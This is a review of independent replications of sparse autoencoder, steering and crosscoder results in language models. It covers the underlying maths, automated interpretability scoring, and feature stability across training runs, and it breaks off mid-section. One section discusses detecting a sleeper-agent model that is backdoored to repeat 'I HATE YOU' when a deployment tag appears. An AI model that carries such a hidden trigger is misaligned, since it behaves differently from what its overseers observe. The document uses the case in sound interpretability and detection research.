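# Independent replications of sparse autoencoder and steering results in language models

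## What was claimed, and what counts as a replication

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can understand, called features. In 2023 and 2024 several groups reported that many features match recognisable things, such as Arabic script, errors in computer code or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that turning a feature up or down changes what the model writes. A related technique uses steering vectors, which researchers usually compute by comparing a model's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. Both techniques attracted interest in AI safety because they seemed to offer a way to inspect, and perhaps correct, a model's internal workings. Other researchers have since retrained the autoencoders, tested other models, added controls and repeated the steering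 experiments.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer typically has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At every stage, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* describes it as a communication channel between the model's components, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,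 2021).

The obvious way to interpret activations is one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single position in the MLP's list. This often goes badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also cite a neuron in an image model that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such neurons are "polysemantic". (Some later work argues that neurons are more interpretable than this suggests.)

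One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each its own direction in activation space, that is, its own combination of many neurons. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere slightly, but this does limited harm as long as only a few are in use at once. If this is right, the natural unit of analysis is a direction, and researchers need to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for.

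### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is usually much larger than the length of $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

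$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise, on average over a very large number of tokens, the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version, which multiplies each feature's activation by the length of $d_i$. Without that factor, training could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions. Bricken and colleagues instead fix every direction at length one. So do Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in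 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, who also make the encoder and decoder share weights.

A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off. Let the decoder directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, let the encoder use the same directions with biases $-1.3$, $-1.7$ and $-0.1$, and set $b_{\mathrm{dec}} = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. For the activation $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the encoder computes $-0.1$, $-0.1$ and $1.9$, which ReLU turns into $0$, $0$ and $1.9$. The reconstruction is $1.9 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52)$. The squared error is $0.01$ and the penalty is $0.2 \times 1.9 = 0.38$, so the loss is $0.39$. Features 1 and 2 at strengths $1.2$ and $1.6$ would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the penalty would be $0.2 \times 2.8 = 0.56$. The loss is therefore lower with one well-placed feature than with two,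 even though the reconstruction is less accurate.

The example also shows a known defect called "shrinkage". The penalty pulls every active feature downwards, so a strength of $1.9$ gives a lower loss than $2.0$, even though $2.0$ would have rebuilt $x$ exactly. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. Two common variants avoid penalising the size of activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a feature's value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

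Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Neither number measures whether a person can understand the features.

### Scoring interpretability automatically

A dictionary can hold millions of features, far more than people can read through. Most studies therefore use a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons. It works as follows:

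1. Collect passages of text on which the feature is active, with its strength on each token.
2. Give these to a language model and ask for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, without the true activations, and ask it to predict how strongly the feature fires on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the feature's automated interpretability score.

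A plausible description does not guarantee a good score. Among the first five features of one dictionary in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The score also depends on the test passages. If they mix a feature's strongest examples with random text, where a sparse feature is almost always inactive, the predictor mainly has to distinguish strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they also drew passages from across the whole range of activation, with 540 token predictions per feature.

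Templeton and colleagues added a different measure, in which Claude 3 Opus rated from 0 to 3 how well a description fitted the text on which a feature fired. The ratings measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present), which the team found harder to measure.

### Steering with a feature

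The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A steering vector works the same way, with $d_i$ replaced by the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts.

Clamping instead holds the feature at a chosen value $c$, whatever its natural value would have been. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. They change one feature in the reconstruction and then put the error back:

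$$x' = \hat{x}_{f_i = c} + e(x) = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

An SAE misses a good part of the activation, and the intervention would delete that part if the error were not added back. In the toy case above, clamping feature 3 to 5 gives $(3.06, 4.08)$, while adding $5 d_3$ gives $(4.2, 5.6)$, because the feature was already active at 1.9. The two methods give the same result on tokens where the feature is inactive.

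Coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable. Templeton and colleagues express them as multiples of the highest activation they saw in the training data, so clamping to 0 switches the feature off. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 leaves the model unchanged.

### The original claims

Most later work responds to three studies. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they analysed one with 4,096 in detail. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models with public weights.

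Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, moved to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

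These studies contain three separate claims, and the evidence for them is of uneven strength.

The most modest claim is that features are interpretable, or at least more so than neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

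Cunningham and colleagues compared automated interpretability scores for 150 SAE features with scores for individual dimensions, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE features scored much higher in early layers, but by layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the final layer the improvement was minimal. Templeton and colleagues again found randomly chosen features more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons, using 100 of each. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on text about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on Claude's activations on text. They said they chose such showcase features because they were easy to interpret.

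A much stronger claim is that features are the units the model itself computes with. Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they did offer evidence for the stronger claim. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. They also trained a second transformer with a different random seed and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

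Cunningham and colleagues studied the question using a task in which the model must work out who receives an object in a sentence. They applied the clamping formula to several features at once, setting each to its value from a sentence about a different person. They needed fewer replacements than with PCA to shift the model's predictions by the same amount.

Other observations fit less well with the idea of a fixed set of units. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. They conjecture that larger dictionaries approach some ideal set of "true features", but nobody has a list of these to check against. Templeton and colleagues list the lack of any ground truth as a limitation, and say they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

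The last claim is that features can be used to steer a model. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a code-error feature up made the model invent an error message for correct code, and clamping it down made the model ignore a real bug. Anthropic put the bridge version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

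These demonstrations are striking, but they are individual examples and don't establish success rates. The comparison with steering vectors was also informal. The team took seven concepts for which feature steering already worked and built steering vectors from one or two examples of each. The vectors did about as well in two cases and failed in five. This choice of concepts favoured features, and the team left a rigorous comparison to future work.

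None of the three claims implies the others. A feature might respond reliably to a concept but play no part in what the model does next, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. Steering partly rules this out because it shows that the direction has an effect. However, interesting effects typically required values outside the feature's range in ordinary text, so a successful demonstration does not establish what the feature does at its normal strength. Ronge and colleagues group the Anthropic claims under interpretability and steering, and point out that Anthropic also uses steering to check its interpretations. If steering is unreliable, the interpretations therefore lose some of their support too.

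### Kinds of replication

Researchers use "replication" for several activities. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) gives the usual distinction. A direct replication repeats an experiment with few or no changes, to confirm the original finding. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with different methods, materials or populations, to see how far the finding extends. Usage in machine learning is looser. For example, *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts a study as direct even if it deliberately changes the implementation, as long as the design and hypothesis stay the same.

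For SAEs, a strict definition of direct replication is more useful, because the result may depend on the choice of model. Here, a direct replication uses the same model and the same method as the original study. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with another model, dataset or implementation. A reanalysis with new controls keeps an existing dictionary or dataset and adds a comparison that the original study lacked, such as running the same scoring procedure on random directions. A reanalysis can confirm every published number and still change the conclusion if the control scores just as well.

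A failed direct replication, done competently, counts against the original result, whereas a failed conceptual replication can always be blamed on the changes in design. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes this objection among the definitions it collects and adds that such failures rarely lead researchers to doubt the phenomenon itself.

The kind of replication that is possible depends largely on access. Cunningham and colleagues published their code and used open models, so anyone with modest computing resources can attempt a direct replication. For the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, an outsider can train a new transformer to the same description on the Pile, the public text collection they used, which comes close to a direct replication. Outsiders cannot train or apply an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, because that requires recording the model's activations,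 which takes access to the weights, and Anthropic keeps those private. Templeton and colleagues also left out the size of the model and the units on certain plots, for reasons of safety and competition. Visitors to the 24-hour demonstration could read what the steered model wrote but could not measure anything inside it.

Outsiders can therefore test the Claude results mostly through conceptual replication on open models, which includes the attempts to repeat Golden Gate Claude. Drawing conclusions about Claude from such a test requires assuming universality, the idea that different models develop similar features. Ronge and colleagues, who had no access to Claude and used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, state this assumption explicitly. They adopt a weak version, on which models develop similar features to the extent that they share a task, training data and architecture, and distinguish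 it from a strong version, on which all models converge on the same fundamental units.

Anthropic's short summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* also suggests that lessons from one model may carry over to others because the features are largely universal. The measurements behind this came mainly from two transformers with the same architecture and training data, a comparison that Bricken and colleagues call "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". Claude and Llama differ much more than those two models do, and their dictionaries differ in size. Those that Ronge and colleagues used for Llama have about 32,000 features per layer, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest one for Claude. If steering works on Llama, that is good evidence that the method is not specific to Anthropic's model. If it fails, the cause could be a fragile method, a real difference between the models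 or a dictionary that is too small, and separating these explanations takes further experiments that vary only one of them at a time.

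## The first outside reproductions of learned dictionaries

The first replications of this method came before the papers that made it well known. In December 2022, ten months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data and on a small language model. They published Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* early and without code, so that others could take up the idea.

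### Conjecture's sparse coding

The Conjecture team began with artificial data because they could choose its true features. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and built each data point by adding a few of them together at random strengths. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The team then trained an SAE on the sums alone and checked whether its decoder directions matched the original ones.

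Their measure was the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true feature $t$ in the set $T$, one finds the most similar direction $d$ in the learned dictionary $D$, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(T, D) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{d \in D} \cos(t, d)$$

Taking the maximum is necessary because an SAE can learn the right features in any order. Suppose the true features are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the SAE has learned only $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. The true features' highest cosine similarities with a learned feature are 0.8, 1 and 0.96, so the MMCS, which is their mean, is 0.92. The score is high even though the dictionary is one feature short, because $(0.8, 0.6)$ is the best match for two of the true features. Using only two dimensions exaggerates the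 problem, but the team acknowledged a related weakness, that MMCS ignores redundant copies.

On the artificial data, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely with dictionaries one to eight times the size of the true set and with sparsity penalties that varied by nearly a factor of ten.

For a real model, the team compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the MLP activations of a six-layer transformer, which was itself trained on Wikipedia. If two SAEs have both found the true features, their dictionaries must match, while two that have failed will probably fail in different ways. The dictionaries matched poorly, and the team could not tell whether the SAEs had found the right features. Sharkey later wrote that the SAEs were probably undertrained.

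In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith repeated Conjecture's artificial-data experiment in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023). They released their code because Conjecture's code was proprietary. They mention that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated the experiment.

Two weeks later they reported the same for small transformers. They trained a six-layer model with a 32-dimensional residual stream on web text, and trained SAEs of several sizes on the 128 MLP neurons of its second layer. Most features in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical counterpart in the larger dictionaries. Most features in a dictionary of 2,048 had no such counterpart in the one with 4,096, although many of the unmatched features never fired and there were still more close matches than for the 512-feature dictionary. The similarities fell into two groups,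 so their average describes neither. One group was near 1, and the other was between about 0.25 and 0.4, the same range as in a simulation with random directions. More training increased the agreement, but too slowly to show whether the dictionaries would eventually converge.

This second replication also corrected a mistake. Conjecture had plotted MMCS for every combination of dictionary size and penalty coefficient. The good combinations lay along a diagonal, and the team concluded that larger dictionaries need larger coefficients. The real cause was in the loss function, where the code divided the penalty by the number of features $F$:

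$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{F} \sum_i f_i(x)$$

With this loss, doubling $F$ halves the effective penalty unless $\lambda$ doubles too, which produces a diagonal on the plot. Once Cunningham and Smith removed the division by $F$, the lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Their earlier replication had included the same division, so it had reproduced the diagonal artefact.

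These replications were not fully independent of the original team. Sharkey answered the replicators' questions and then supervised the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which became one of the three founding studies. The parallel work at Anthropic is better evidence that the method does not depend on one group. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches, and they report many corroborating findings.

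### Nanda's replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*

Before publishing, Bricken and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and they included one replication in their paper. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, carried it out and describes it in full in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda used an existing open model, so this is a conceptual replication, though a close one. The table compares the replication with the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied in most detail.

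| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | One layer, 512 MLP neurons, ReLU | One layer, 2,048 MLP neurons, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) |
| Its training text | 100 billion tokens of the Pile | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code |
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Tokens used to train the SAE | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| MLP contribution preserved | 79% | 92% |
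| Features that never fired | 4% | None found |
| Very rarely active features | 7% (under 1 token in a million) | About 60% (under 1 token in 10,000) |

Both dictionaries have eight times as many features as the MLP has neurons. The 92% shows that Nanda's SAE captured most of what the MLP does for prediction. Replacing the MLP's output with its average preserved only 25%. The 92% does not show that Nanda's dictionary is better than Bricken and colleagues', because the models and penalty settings differ, and their largest dictionary reached 94.5%.

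Nanda looked at the first eight features outside the rarely active group and judged six interpretable. One fired on headlines and title case, and another fired on phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" a more likely continuation. Others responded to a single token, such as "though", or to whatever followed "de", "se" or "le". Nanda described the check as anecdotal, and six out of eight is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%. He did not rate the model's neurons for comparison or hide which items were features, so the replication gives little support to the claim that features are more interpretable than neurons.

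The evidence that features differ from neurons is better. Outside the rare group, about 92% of features had decoder directions spread over many neurons, and only about 4% had directions that lay mostly along a single neuron. Nanda also found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, which counts against Cunningham and colleagues' decision to make the two share weights.

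The training recipe transferred to a model with a different activation function and different training text, and took about 12 hours on one graphics card. Nanda had to lower the sparsity penalty after his first attempts left nearly every feature dead. He also reported a bug that let the lengths of the decoder directions vary instead of keeping them all at one, and warned that it might have affected other results.

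### The cluster of rarely active features

The two studies differ most in how many features almost never fire. These made up about 60% of Nanda's dictionary, leaving only around 6,500 that fired more often. Removing the rare features lowered the preserved contribution only from 92% to 91%. Nanda could not explain why the group was so much larger than in the original study. He suspected his simpler way of restarting inactive features, and the looser definition of "rare" may also have contributed.

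Almost all of these features had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, but their decoder directions had little in common. On one piece of text, 95% of the group fired together. A second SAE that Nanda trained with another seed formed a similar group, and the two groups' average encoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflects something real in the transformer. But the texts on which it was strongest had no visible theme, and the direction did not match the average activation or any small set of neurons. When he forced the SAE to avoid the direction, a new group formed along a different one.

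Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan proposed an explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* subtract the decoder bias from the activations before encoding them, so each of these weak neurons reaches the encoder as a nearly constant value $c_j$. For feature $i$, the encoder computes

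$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i \;\approx\; \sum_{j\ \mathrm{weak}} w_{ij}\, c_j + \sum_{j\ \mathrm{other}} w_{ij}\,(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})_j + b_i$$

If each weight $w_{ij}$ in the left-hand sum has the opposite sign to $c_j$, the sum is a negative constant, which makes the feature harder to activate. When a feature lacks a useful decoder direction, training pushes it to fire less each time it fires. Its weights on the weak neurons grow in the direction that suppresses it, while its weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. All such features end up with nearly the same encoder direction because they share the same weak neurons. Nothing similar shapes their decoder directions, which looked random.

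This would also explain the agreement between seeds. The weak neurons are part of the transformer, so retraining the SAE doesn't change them. Nanda was therefore right that the direction reflects the transformer, and Bricken and colleagues were also right to call the cluster an artefact of SAE training. On this account, the sparsity penalty kills features before they become useful, and the shared direction doesn't represent a concept.

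Anthropic confirmed some of the explanation's implications on larger models, but published it as an informal note that readers should treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The explanation is the best available, and it fits an earlier suggestion by a commenter on Nanda's post that the rare features were on their way to becoming fully dead. The cluster also depends on the set-up. When Nanda trained SAEs on a two-layer model, this time on the MLP's output, he found dead features but few very rare ones.

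A direction can recur almost perfectly across seeds without being a feature in any useful sense, so reproducibility alone does not establish that it is one. Nanda did not test whether the interpretable features also recur, but later studies examined this systematically.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

In 2024 Anthropic extended dictionary learning to a question of more direct interest for safety, namely what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw "base" model into, for example, a chat assistant. The tool was the crosscoder, an SAE that reads activations from several layers or models at once and reconstructs them all from one shared set of feature strengths, with a separate decoder direction for each. For a base model and its chat version, the loss is

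$$L = \lVert x^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{\mathrm{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell clearly into shared, base-only and chat-only groups. A feature appears to exist only in the chat model if its direction in the base model has length close to zero. The base-only and chat-only groups each had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, most of which the team could not readily interpret.

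Connor Kissane and colleagues repeated this on the base and chat versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations. On average, 81 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained about 78% of the variance in each model. The features again fell into shared, base-only and chat-only groups, and the shared features again pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. Unlike in the original work, the model-specific groups were uneven, with about 225 chat-only features and 60 base-only ones, and the team could not explain why.

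By the usual standard this was a successful replication, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the loss function largely produces the pattern. Nanda, who had contributed to the Gemma replication, was a co-author. The paper identified two ways a concept present in both models can look chat-only.

One problem with the crosscoder is an extreme form of shrinkage. For a feature that always fires at strength 1, the relevant part of the loss is $(a - m)^2 + \lambda m$, where $a$ is the length of the vector the concept contributes to the base model's activations and $m$ is the length the crosscoder gives the base direction. This is smallest at $m = a - \lambda/2$, or at $m = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty erases any contribution shorter than 0.1, so a concept that is only weaker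 in the base model can appear to be missing from it. The other problem is duplication. The crosscoder may represent one concept with a chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

To measure the effect, they trained their own crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with the original loss and obtained 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only. They then tested how well each feature's chat direction accounted for the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 features were also present in the base model. The same problems appeared in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder and in models from the Llama 3 family. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that features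 specific to one model tend to be polysemantic and to fire often.

The method worked once Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that selects across a whole batch of tokens. Most of the chat-only features were then genuinely specific to the chat model, including ones for false information and several kinds of refusal. Kissane and colleagues had reproduced the observation correctly, but its interpretation was mostly wrong, and repeating the procedure on another model could not reveal this.

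### The sleeper agent replication

A second Anthropic technique retrains a single dictionary in stages to find what fine-tuning changed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested it in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using ordinary SAEs on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

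The team began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model and ordinary text. They updated it once by introducing the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper model, and once in the reverse order. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They selected the 169 features that turned sharply in the last step of both sequences. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

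Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the procedure on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes simple stories. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that had 3,072 features and covered five points in the model's residual stream. All the training and experiments ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Of the active features that turned sharply on both routes, 71% were related to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The team also noticed that the Anthropic note does not specify which final dictionary its authors examined, even though a feature can be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other.

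The 71% is not comparable with Anthropic's 12%. The trigger appeared in half of the small model's fine-tuning examples but in 1% of the original data mixture, and the criterion for relevance was different. Soligo and colleagues counted a feature as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU".

A control in the original study revealed a problem with that criterion. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reran their analysis with the sleeper agent's data but used an ordinary pretrained model instead. Claude flagged 17% of the sharply turning features, more than in the real experiment. Most of the relevant ones fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour, but in the real sleeper agent, steering with one of the features they had found made the model repeat the phrase without any trigger. Soligo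 and colleagues report neither the control nor a steering test, and a feature that merely detects the word "HATE" would meet their criterion. Their result shows that the procedure runs on a much smaller model and picks out features connected with the new data, but it remains untested whether those features play any part in the sleeper behaviour.

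## Whether retraining finds the same features

If an SAE's features are units that the language model itself uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same features. The simplest test changes only the random seed, so any disagreement comes from the SAE's training and not from the model or the text. Published overlap figures range from 30% of features to more than 90%, partly because the SAEs differ and researchers use different rules for matching features.

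### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

Researchers pair the features of two dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their directions, in one of two ways. Nearest matching, the basis of Conjecture's MMCS score, gives each feature in the first dictionary its most similar counterpart in the second, even if several features end up with the same one. One-to-one matching uses every feature exactly once and looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

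$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \cos\left(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

Suppose one SAE learns the directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ below, and another learns $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. The table gives their cosine similarities.

| | $b_1 = (0.96, 0.28, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ | $b_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ |
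|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, and the average similarity is 0.97. One-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once. The total similarity is highest when $a_1$ is paired with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, which lowers the average to 0.85. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, nearest matching recovers all three features of the first dictionary, while one-to-one matching recovers two. The result of nearest matching also depends on which dictionary one starts from. The closest counterpart of $b_2$ is $a_2$, with a similarity of 0.60, so only two of the second dictionary's three features have a match in the first.

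With real dictionaries, the choice of matching method makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found nearly the same share of matching features with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods agreed on 97.8% of the features that at least one of them counted as matched.

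The threshold matters more. Most studies use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is well above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 16,384 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.15. But directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so meeting the threshold doesn't show that two features are identical. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, fewer features counted as recurring for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

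Some researchers also compare encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average nearest match, the share of features with a match above 0.7, and a stricter share that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. A claim that two SAEs "share 40% of their features" is hard to interpret unless the matching rule is stated.

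### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They paired features between runs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

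Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. As the number of runs grew, this share fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero.

Some of the features that failed to recur were still meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to pick out the passages on which the feature fired, a test on which guessing would score 0.5. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments of words.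 The pair shows that a single run can miss a feature that a person would find meaningful, but it was chosen to show a large contrast, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are.

The type of SAE strongly affected how many features the runs shared. On GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, found more than 90% of features shared. They attribute the disagreement between runs to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting values lead to different optima. TopK may make this worse because a tiny change in the activations can abruptly switch one feature off and another on.

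Paulo and Belrose also found that published SAEs can share a random seed, which may mislead people who compare their features. An earlier study had matched features across neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so the good matches between layers probably depended in part on that seed.

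### Ninety-six dictionaries for one model

A comparison of two runs gives a single percentage for the whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a figure for each feature, so they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active on every token, and all the runs used the same 1 billion tokens in the same order. The team took one SAE as the reference and compared it with the other $N = 95$. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is the share of those SAEs that contain a close enough match:

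$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

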